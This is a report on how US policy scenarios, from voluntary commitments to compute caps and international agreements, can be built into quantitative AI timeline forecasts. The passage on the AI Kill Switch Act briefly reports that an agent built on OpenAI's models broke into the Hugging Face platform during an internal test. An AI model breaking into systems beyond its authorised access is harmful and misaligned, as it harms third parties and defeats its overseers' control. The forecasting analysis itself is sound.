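# Representing US policy scenarios in quantitative AI timeline models

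## How AI timeline models work and where policy enters them

An AI timeline model is a quantitative method for estimating when AI will first reach a stated level of capability. Its output, a timeline forecast, is a probability distribution over that date. The models mostly describe technology and investment: the growth of computing power, the discovery of better training methods, and the speed-up that AI itself brings to research. US law can affect all of these because several leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are American. To represent US policy in a model, a forecaster describes the rules that might come into force, judges how likely each is, and estimates how much each would slow AI development.

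The forecast has to be a distribution because the uncertainty is so wide. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the chance of full coding automation at 10% by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. A rule does not shift every part of the distribution equally, because it has no effect on the arrival date in scenarios where the milestone arrives before the rule takes effect.

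### Milestones

Forecasters who disagree about dates are sometimes forecasting different events, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). The easiest milestone to measure is a model's time horizon. This is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures time horizons. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs each AI agent on the same tasks, fits a logistic curve relating the probability of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

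The resulting figure measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work unattended, and an AI does not necessarily succeed on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The AI Futures Project defines its milestones by comparing AI with the people it could replace. Automated Coder (AC) is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Between the two, the group also forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best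 human researchers without AI. No benchmark score determines when any of these milestones has been reached. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite horizon does.

How much a law can change a forecast depends on which milestone is being forecast. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much, but their probabilities for TED-AI arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65% (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). On that forecast, a law that took effect in January 2028 would probably be too late to delay SAR but could still delay TED-AI.

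### Extrapolating a measured trend

The simplest models extend a trend. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put the 50% time horizon of frontier models such as OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. A forecaster picks a target, counts the doublings needed to reach it and multiplies by the doubling time. Going from 110 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings, or almost four years at seven months each and a little over two years at four months each. The same method works with other quantities. Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI Futures Project's executive director, estimated in August 2026 that AI made software engineers at AI companies twice as fast, that the gain above 1x doubled every five months, and that AC would correspond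 to a 20x speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in about May 2028.

Critics doubt that the time-horizon trend is a good guide to performance on real work. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR based its human completion times on a very small and biased sample of people. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that task horizons inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some support to the view that horizons are shorter on OpenAI's internal work than on METR's suite. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, although models released months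 earlier had much longer horizons on METR's suite. The same data give less support to Naam's claim about slow growth, since the October figure is double the 23% of March. METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that AI agents do worse on messier ones.

A trend in calendar time has no variable that represents a law. Its doubling time reflects everything that drove past progress, including the policy of those years. A forecaster can lengthen the doubling time by judgement, but the trend can't be used to work out how much. Policy can also enter through release dates, because METR's published series covers public models. A rule that held back every finished model for six months would move later points on the chart six months to the right, even if research inside the companies continued unchanged.

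A rule's effect also won't be easy to detect in the measurements after the fact. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, or about two years of progress at the long-run rate, so a delay of a few months would be too small to detect. METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, but it still describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

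### Modelling the inputs to research

Other models derive AI progress from its inputs, which are computing power, human labour, algorithms and AI's own contribution to research. Cotra's "biological anchors" report of 2020 estimated how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and when developers would have that much. Two later models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and the research group Epoch's GATE, added a feedback loop. They divide AI research into many tasks, and AI takes over a growing share of them. This speeds up software improvements, which make the next AI more capable. These models track "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. The AI Futures Model keeps this structure but estimates the effective compute needed for AC from trends in time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue rather than from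 comparisons with the brain. Once AI can do the coding, progress in the model depends heavily on the supply of compute for experiments and on "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

A policy can be represented as a change to a specific part of a timeline model. A limit on the size of training runs, for example, reduces the compute that goes into training an AI model. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project rebuilt part of its timeline model to simulate the leading developer's training run explicitly. One reason was to let *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and later forecasts estimate the effect of policies that cut the compute available for AI development. A rule could instead leave a company's total compute alone and restrict the share used for research, which includes training and experiments that advance capability but not serving customers. It could also restrict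 the use of AI agents in the company's own research.

That last lever has become important. METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and found that the company's benchmark scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI. Lifland and colleagues infer from the report that AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. If a rule removed that help entirely and nothing else changed, Anthropic's pace would drop to about 60% of its present level (1/1.7). A model that represented policy only as a cap on training compute would not capture this slowdown.

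However, the public evidence for this estimate is thin. It covers a single company, and Anthropic redacted the most important data, according to Mother Jones's *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). OpenAI took a different kind of measure by asking its own researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. These answers give a crude exchange rate between coding agents and compute, both of which a rule might restrict, but the researchers like these tools and may overvalue them.

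### Asking people

Surveys and prediction platforms ask people for dates or probabilities without requiring them to specify a mechanism. The results depend heavily on the question. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also differed a great deal depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year or in what year it would reach a given probability. At the end of 2025, the aggregate forecast from Metaculus and Manifold, two online prediction platforms, was a 50% chance of AGI by 2030.

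A rule affects this kind of forecast only through the respondent's judgement. Someone who answers "2047" may expect strict regulation or none, and readers cannot tell which from the median. Researchers can address this by asking for a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if a stated event occurs, such as the passage of a law. Even then, a 69-year disagreement between two definitions would obscure a policy effect of two or three years, unless the same people answer two versions of the question that differ only in the policy.

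Forecasters also use judgement to adjust the results of mathematical models. In January 2026, Cotra's extrapolation implied a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours because recent progress looked faster, and by March she considered even that much too conservative. Brendan Halstead, who helped build the AI Futures Model, thought its 70% probability of AC by January 2030 was overconfident and lowered it to 60%. Such adjustments are reasonable, but forecasters should record whether they have included an allowance for regulation. Otherwise, a policy scenario added later may count the same slowdown twice.

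### Delaying development and delaying deployment

Some rules delay the development of a capability, and others delay only its release to customers. A cap on research compute delays development because the company runs fewer experiments and reaches AC later. A requirement for government approval before release delays only deployment, since the company may already have the model and may be using it while it waits for approval.

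The difference is large in practice, because the systems that METR credits with speeding up Anthropic's research were unreleased internal models. An approval rule that did not cover internal use would not have stopped them from contributing. AC is defined by what a company could do without its engineers, so it can arrive before the public sees the model responsible. The direct effect of a release rule on a forecast of AC is therefore close to zero. Indirect effects could delay AC or bring it forward, since lost sales would leave less money for new data centres, while a delayed launch could free computing power for research. A release rule might matter a great deal for a forecast of when AI displaces office workers.

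### Slowdown and delay

Two numbers describe the strength of a rule. The slowdown factor is the speed of capability progress under the rule divided by the speed without it, so 0.5 means half speed. The delay is how much later a milestone arrives because of the rule. If a milestone would take two more years to reach without the rule, it takes four at half speed, so the delay is two years. If *T* is the remaining time without the rule and *s* is the slowdown factor, a rule that starts at once and lasts until the milestone causes a delay of *T*/*s* − *T*.

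The same slowdown factor can therefore produce very different delays. With six months of progress remaining, half speed adds only six months. The delay also depends on how long the rule lasts. If the half-speed rule in the two-year example lapses after one year, developers have made half a year's progress by then and need another year and a half, so the milestone slips by six months. The dispute between Naam and the AI Futures Project over current capabilities thus also affects estimates of policy delay, because a lasting rule can add more calendar time when more work remains.

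Nobody knows which rules will be in force, so each policy regime (the set of rules in force over a period) also needs a regime weight. This is the probability that the regime is in force at a given date. If a forecaster gives the permanent half-speed regime a weight of 25% and assumes no slowdown otherwise, the average delay in the two-year example is six months. But the delay is two years in one scenario and zero in the other, so a forecaster should keep the separate distributions until the end.

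Adding US policy to a timeline model requires answering five questions in order, because each answer depends on the ones before it.

1. What does the baseline, the forecast as it stands before the forecaster adds any policy scenario, already assume about policy?
2. Which policy regimes are possible, from voluntary commitments to a halt or an international agreement?
3. How likely is each regime at each date, given that a law passed after the milestone arrives cannot delay it?
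4. How much would each regime slow progress toward the chosen milestone, and for how long?
5. How do the resulting distributions combine, once the forecaster has multiplied each by its regime weight?

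## What published forecasts already assume about US policy

A forecaster has to find out whether a published forecast's dates already allow for regulation before adding a US policy scenario to it. The AI Futures Project now explicitly leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecasts. Survey and prediction platform questions about dates usually don't mention policy, so each respondent allows for whatever regulation they expect.

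### Counting policy twice or not at all

In the earlier example, a milestone is 24 months away without the rule, and a 25% chance of a permanent half-speed rule raises the average wait to 30 months. A forecaster who takes the 30-month figure from a survey, without realising that respondents had already allowed for the rule, and then adjusts for it again will get 37.5 months. If the rule cut progress to a quarter of its speed, the same mistake would add more than two and a half years. The opposite mistake is to treat the 24-month figure as a prediction and make no adjustment for the rule. In the half-speed case, that estimate is six months too short.

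In 2022, Ajeya Cotra moved her median for transformative AI (AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution) from about 2050 to about 2040. A commenter objected that a model that leaves out interruptions from outside AI research could miss the most important factor, if regulation delayed progress by, say, 20 years. That delay would be twice as large as Cotra's revision. The objection is a good one when such a model is used to predict the calendar date. It is weaker when the goal is to estimate how much a rule would change that date, because the estimate has to start from a forecast without the rule. Leaving out these interruptions is an error only if nobody adds their effects in a second step.

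### How the AI Futures Project changed its condition

The AI Futures Project published forecasts in December 2025 and in April, August and November 2026, not all on the same question. In December, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder (AC) was late 2029 and Eli Lifland's was in 2032. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved these to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The group gave four reasons, none of which concerned regulation: faster progress in coding agents, their growing revenue, a comparison with its own earlier scenario, and the short timelines of some company researchers.

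Neither the December nor the April forecast has a clear policy condition. In an appendix to the August update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it had not made clear whether it was forecasting actual arrival dates or dates in a world without government intervention. Its supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had not thought much about this, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. The group has since edited those materials, so a reader today may find the August wording attached to a model from December.

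From August onwards, the AI Futures Project's forecasts are conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. The group considers this more informative than guessing the likelihood of various levels of slowdown. It is not predicting that governments will do nothing. Eleven days before the August update, according to the group's list of posts, four of its members and a co-author published proposals for domestic AI regulation, titled "How to pace the US frontier".

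The forecasters also recorded why they departed from the model's results in August, so readers can check whether they had already allowed for policy. Lifland lengthened his timelines because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because a shortage of training data might slow progress. Brendan Halstead also allowed for unknown problems, and thought that AI's weaknesses in judgement and alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) might become the bottleneck for AC. These reasons are technical, so adding a policy scenario would not count the same delay twice unless the policy targeted the same bottleneck. For example, if developers would have to spend a year improving alignment anyway, a law requiring that work would delay them by less than a year.

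On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues published much shorter timelines after METR's report on Anthropic. All of them now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of SAR arriving before 2029. Lifland's median, which was about 2030 according to a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, is now 2027.

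The methods behind the November forecast give different dates. Extrapolating AI's research taste in a straight line gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Extrapolating the speed-up that researchers report gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the AI Futures Model simulations in which AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive, had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May moves the date later. None of these methods includes a new rule, so the spread between their dates reflects uncertainty about technology and makes no allowance for policy.

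The November condition is also slightly looser than the August one. August's "as fast as is technically feasible" excludes every avoidable delay, including a company's decision to pause for a month. November's "no substantial deliberate slowdown" allows small delays, but "substantial" is not quantified. Both conditions apply to voluntary slowdowns as well as legally required ones, so a forecaster who adds only legislation to these forecasts still leaves out the possibility that companies agree to slow down.

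The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which AI takes over AI research, with a "slowdown" ending and a "race" ending. The slowdown ending is meant to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so it illustrates a policy choice without estimating its likelihood. The main story also assumes that by mid-2026 China would have consolidated its AI projects and heavily prioritised acquiring computing power. The AI Futures Project judged in August that this had probably not happened. Anyone who uses the scenario's dates as a baseline also adopts assumptions like this one about what governments will do.

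### The policy already inside a trend

A fitted trend doesn't state a policy assumption, so the forecaster has to infer one from the rules in force during the period its data cover. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fits several candidate curves to four measures of capability and compares how well each curve predicts data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The comparison is a sensible test of a curve's shape, but it doesn't test the policy assumption. If the data used for testing come from the same years of light regulation, a curve can predict them well and still be a poor guide to progress under a strict law.

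METR's estimate for Anthropic also depends on a reference period. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) gives that period as March 2024 to October 2025. US policy was permissive then and has changed slowly since. Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent auditing are slowly taking shape through state laws, agreements with the White House and negotiations in Congress, while evaluators such as METR still get access only when companies choose to grant it. A scenario in which policy continues this way needs no adjustment, because the trend already includes its effect on speed. A general deduction for regulation would count the existing rules twice.

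To model a stricter regime, the forecaster needs the slowdown relative to the policy in force during the data period, not relative to a world with no rules. Suppose existing rules hold progress to 95% of its unregulated speed and a new law would hold it to 50%. The slowdown factor to apply to the trend is then 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The correction is probably small now because existing rules are light. It would matter more if a forecaster fitted a trend to two years of data collected under a strict law. To model that law's repeal, the forecaster would need a factor above 1.

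This also qualifies the AI Futures Project's condition. The model behind the August forecast starts from measured rates, such as growth of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. Developers achieved those rates under the laws and company policies of the time, so the forecast is closer to "no slowdown beyond those already in the data" than to the greatest speed that technology allows. The same applies to Kokotajlo's comparison of actual progress with *AI 2027*. In August, the AI Futures Project found that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, a figure that includes any slowing caused by rules in 2025 and 2026.

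Release decisions can also affect a trend. According to Mowshowitz, the estimated acceleration at Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when the data included recent internal models. A trend fitted only to public models may already include some of the delay before release, so adding an approval rule could count part of that delay twice.

### Forecasts with an unstated allowance for policy

Metaculus has two long-running questions on general AI. In July 2026 its list of questions showed a median of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". Both questions ask when a system will be devised, tested and publicly announced, and neither includes a condition about regulation. Because the announcement must be public, a rule that led a company to keep a system secret would delay the answer even if development continued.

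The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the panel gave a median probability of 80%.

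Although the condition that AGI arrives before 2100 doesn't mention policy, it excludes every future in which a ban or an international agreement prevents AGI for the rest of the century. It keeps futures in which regulation merely delays AGI, and also excludes those in which AGI proves too difficult. Multiplying the 50% chance of AGI by 2050 by the 80% chance of arrival before 2100 gives an unconditional chance of about 40% by 2050. This is approximate because the two medians come from separate answers. To model a lasting ban, a forecaster would first need to restore the missing 20%, then estimate how much of it already represents bans.

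If respondents stated their policy expectations, removing the allowance would be simple. If *M* is the average wait they give, *p* the probability they attach to a lasting rule that starts at once, and *s* the fraction of normal speed at which progress continues under it, the average wait without the rule is *M*/(1 + *p*(1/*s* − 1)). With the earlier figures of 30 months, 25% and half speed, this gives the original 24 months. The formula works for averages but not for medians, which can move much less when a severe rule is unlikely. Neither *p* nor *s* is available for the Metaculus or Forecasting Research Institute forecasts, so these are better used to check the final result, after the forecaster has built a baseline from another source and combined it with the policy regimes.

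Individual forecasters can be ambiguous too. Mowshowitz disagrees with the AI Futures Project and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little under 50%, without stating a policy condition. He does state one in the next sentence, where he writes that it would be surprising to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028 "if we do nothing to slow down". Suppose his 2027 number was 45% with all policies included, and he thought there was a 10% chance of a slowdown that would prevent SAR that year. His probability without a slowdown would then be 0.45/0.90, or 50%, so the condition could account for much of the apparent disagreement.

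The table brings these forecasts together. The last column is the adjustment needed before a forecaster adds a policy scenario.

| Forecast | Date | Milestone | Median | Stated policy condition | Adjustment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AC | Kokotajlo late 2029; Lifland 2032 | Unclear | Calculate with and without an existing allowance |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo mid-2028; Lifland mid-2030 | Unclear | Calculate with and without an existing allowance |
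| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | SAR | Kokotajlo about the end of 2028; Lifland about 2030 | As fast as technically feasible | Add all slowdowns beyond those in the data, voluntary ones included |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Add substantial slowdowns, voluntary ones included |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 | None | Use as a check, or remove the unstated allowance |
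| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | Use as a check, or remove the unstated allowance |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI | Experts 2050; superforecasters 2047 | None, but arrival before 2100 | Restore the 20% chance of no arrival by 2100, then treat like Metaculus |

### Why the medians differ so much

The medians in the table range from 2027 to 2050, and policy conditions can explain only a small part of that range. Suppose the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel agreed that, without new rules, AI could match top human experts by 2031, five years after the survey. For regulation alone to move the date to 2050, it would have to slow progress to about a fifth of its normal speed for 24 years, and the panel would have to consider that a typical outcome.

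The AI Futures Project's change of condition in August is a weak test of whether its earlier forecasts included a large allowance for regulation. Removing one should have brought the dates forward considerably, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* describes the overall change since April as slight. There is no sign that a large allowance was removed, although the group changed its methods at the same time, which could have hidden an effect, and some members had never included an allowance.

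In some comparisons, definitions explain more of the difference between forecasts than policy assumptions do. The two Metaculus questions share the same policy future, yet their medians are more than four years apart. The harder question requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. In the 2023 survey of AI academics, the gap between forecasts under different definitions was far larger. SAR in 2027 is also a narrower event than AGI in 2050, since it only requires AI to do AI research.

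But the definitions don't explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecasts AGI so much later than the AI Futures Project does. The panel's AGI has to be better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. TED-AI has to beat top human experts, which requires at least as much skill, yet Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028. Most of this gap must come from different views about the technology and from the date of the evidence. The panel answered about six months before METR's report, and Lifland's median for SAR moved by about three years in less than three months after he took the report into account. Naam, who had seen the recent data, still disputes such short forecasts.

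Policy could explain more of the smaller gaps between forecasts. In August, Lifland expected SAR in about 2030, two or three years before the Metaculus median for the first general AI system. A 25% chance of a lasting half-speed rule would add about a year to the average wait from his starting point, and the robot requirement could explain some of the remaining difference.

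## Defining policy scenarios and giving them probabilities

Once a forecaster knows what policy the baseline assumes, the next task is to describe the rules that might replace it and estimate how likely each one is. Each scenario needs to specify a rule, which labels such as "a Democratic Congress" and "tough regulation" don't do. Democrats are now close to certain to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Their control changes how likely each rule is, but it could produce anything from legislative deadlock to a halt to AI development. "Tough regulation" is too vague. Two forecasters who expect exactly the same laws might give it probabilities of 60% and 20% because one has mandatory audits in mind and the other a cap on training runs.

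Policy scenarios must not overlap, or the forecaster will count some futures twice. Together they must cover every possible future, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Each scenario also needs a resolution rule, a written test for deciding afterwards whether it occurred. The rule specifies what companies must do, which authority requires it, from what date, and the penalty for refusing.

A bill's name is a poor substitute for a resolution rule. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a SAFE AI Act, part of Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 framework, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lead the testing of AI models. In November, Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced three House members' outline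 of a different and much stricter SAFE AI Act. A question based only on whether "the SAFE AI Act" passes could resolve as yes if either one passed.

### Five policy regimes

The five regimes in the table run from the least restrictive to the most restrictive.

| Regime | What companies must do | Authority | In force from | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Nothing beyond their own promises | None | Any date when no other regime is in force | None in law |
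| Disclosure and audit rules | Publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent audits | State or federal law | The first date on which a company must comply | Fines |
| Pre-release approval | Pass a government check before releasing a model | State or federal law | The first date on which an unchecked release is illegal | Fines or forced withdrawal of the model |
| Limits on research compute, up to a halt | Keep training and experiments below a cap, which may be zero | State or federal law, or an order with legal force | The first date on which the cap applies | Fines or forced shutdown |
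| Verified international agreement | Obey limits that at least the US and China accept and that inspectors can check | A treaty or executive agreement, backed by US law | The first date on which the limits apply and inspections can begin | Fines or shutdown at home, and agreed consequences for a country that cheats |

Real laws often combine several of these requirements. When more than one regime is in force, only the most restrictive counts, so that the regimes don't overlap. A treaty that caps American research compute, for example, counts as an international agreement and not also as a domestic limit. But a treaty counts as an international agreement only if it restricts development. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework includes a secure channel to China for reporting serious AI incidents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That channel might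 prevent a crisis, but it wouldn't count because it would not slow research.

For the five regimes to cover every case, a forecaster has to decide how to classify laws that don't clearly fit one. A ban on using AI agents for AI research belongs with the limits on compute, because both slow development before a model is finished. A law that only made developers liable for harm would not change the regime, and neither would restrictions on building data centres, which act through the supply of compute. Such laws can still affect timelines, but a forecaster should adjust the baseline for them rather than add a sixth regime.

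These details matter because people could reasonably place the US in three different regimes in December 2026. Federal policy has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, as CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes. But California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). New York's similar law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Shakeel Hashim writes that a licensing bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, which suggests that the US has informal pre-release approval.

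Under the rules in the table, the current regime is disclosure and audit. State law counts because a legal duty has the same effect on a developer whichever government imposes it. Informal approval doesn't count unless a company that ignores it faces a legal penalty, although any delay it causes is already part of recent trends. A forecaster who counted only federal statutes would classify the current regime as voluntary commitments. Either convention can work if the forecaster uses it for both the baseline and every later date.

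### How these regimes differ from published scenarios

The best-known alternative sets of scenarios have other purposes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to advanced AI and uses them to organise about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that thinks the current course will probably lead to extinction.

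In "Off Switch and Halt", countries build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development, then use them to impose a global moratorium that could last decades. In "US National Project", the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. "Light-Touch" resembles the present, with private companies developing AI under limited regulation. In "Threat of Sabotage", development is slow because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects.

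| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in | Closest policy regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid | Verified international agreement |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High | None |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid | Voluntary commitments, or disclosure and audit rules |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid | None |

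The middle four columns show how much of each risk Barnett and Scher think the scenario involves ("bad lock-in" means the permanent entrenchment of harmful values or rulers). These ratings help readers choose between strategies, but the categories are too coarse for forecasters to assign useful probabilities in the range where most American legislation falls. Light-Touch, for example, could include both a law requiring annual audits and a law requiring none. The scenarios also follow one another. A country could spend years under Light-Touch while building an Off Switch, so a probability for either would mean little without a date.

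However, a list of laws leaves out the two scenarios without a matching regime, a national project and sabotage. A national project would change who runs AI development, and it could speed development up under any set of rules, including audits, approval or even a cap on private companies. Sabotage could slow American companies down without any US rule. Both are better treated as adjustments to speed within a regime.

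### The political inputs in December 2026

The November 2026 midterm elections determine how many Republican votes a bill needs. When the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). They will also hold 56 Senate seats to 44, as CBS News confirmed after the last race in *Peltola wins Alaska 2026 Senate election* (2026).

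Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so a bill that every Democrat supports needs four Republicans. President Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member votes, that is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the same bill would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

It may be easier to attach AI rules to legislation that the president can't realistically reject, such as government funding or the annual defence bill. National Law Review (2026) expects that standalone AI bills will need either to win bipartisan support or to be attached to legislation of this kind. It also says that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation, and that comprehensive legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident.

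A model's veto probability should depend on the rule. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described Trump in September as still opposed to regulation, and he has dismissed calls to slow AI as "negative forces". But CNA reports that his administration forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. The White House's superintelligence group, SI Force, has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. The administration might accept a law that requires audits and blocks some models, since it already does both. It has shown much less willingness to limit research.

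Public opinion gives members of Congress a reason to act, though perhaps not a strong one. In an October survey, 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation, and in one exit poll, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. But the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points to an October poll in which fewer than 1% of voters called AI and data centres their most important issue, and to a Gallup poll in which they ranked tenth out of 11. Although many people want regulation, few Republican senators are likely to lose their seats for opposing it. This suggests a moderate probability that a strong bill passes and a low probability that Congress would override a veto.

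### What the main bills would put in force

Several bills would create new federal powers over frontier AI. The table lists each bill under the regime that would follow if it became law and officials used only its routine powers.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Routine requirement | Regime | Exceptional power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan originally; Trahan's revision lacks Obernolte | Independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments | Disclosure and audit | Emergency order suspending development, release or internal use |
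| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran | Maintain the ability to shut systems down; report incidents | Disclosure and audit | Order to slow or shut down a system after an incident |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Government approval before release | Pre-release approval | Power to block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act (House draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government testing before internal or external use | Pre-release approval | Limits on research inputs or the growth of capabilities |
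| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Limits on research compute, up to a halt | None needed for the pause |

An emergency power shouldn't count as a regime until somebody uses it. The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's development of a model only if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If the secretary never issued an order, the act would in practice affect most research through its audits and reports.

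The House version of the SAFE AI Act is the most important of these bills for a timeline model. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require companies to keep within limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on inputs to frontier development. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. The bill would not itself set a cap, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that it passes and then, separately, the chance that CAISI imposes a limit strict enough to affect the timeline. Testing before internal use could also delay research, unlike a rule that covers only public release.

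The AI Kill Switch Act shows why a resolution rule should be based on a law's text rather than its title. Members of Congress introduced the bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during an internal test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered the event that prompted it. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order, but they would have little effect on a company's internal AI research if the law didn't cover its research models.

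Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, and Congress would have to approve the charters of those worth at least $1 billion. Her plan is a framework and has not been introduced as a bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies*, 2026). It is therefore better evidence of the range of Democratic opinion than of what could be in force by 2028.

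### Two forecasting workshops

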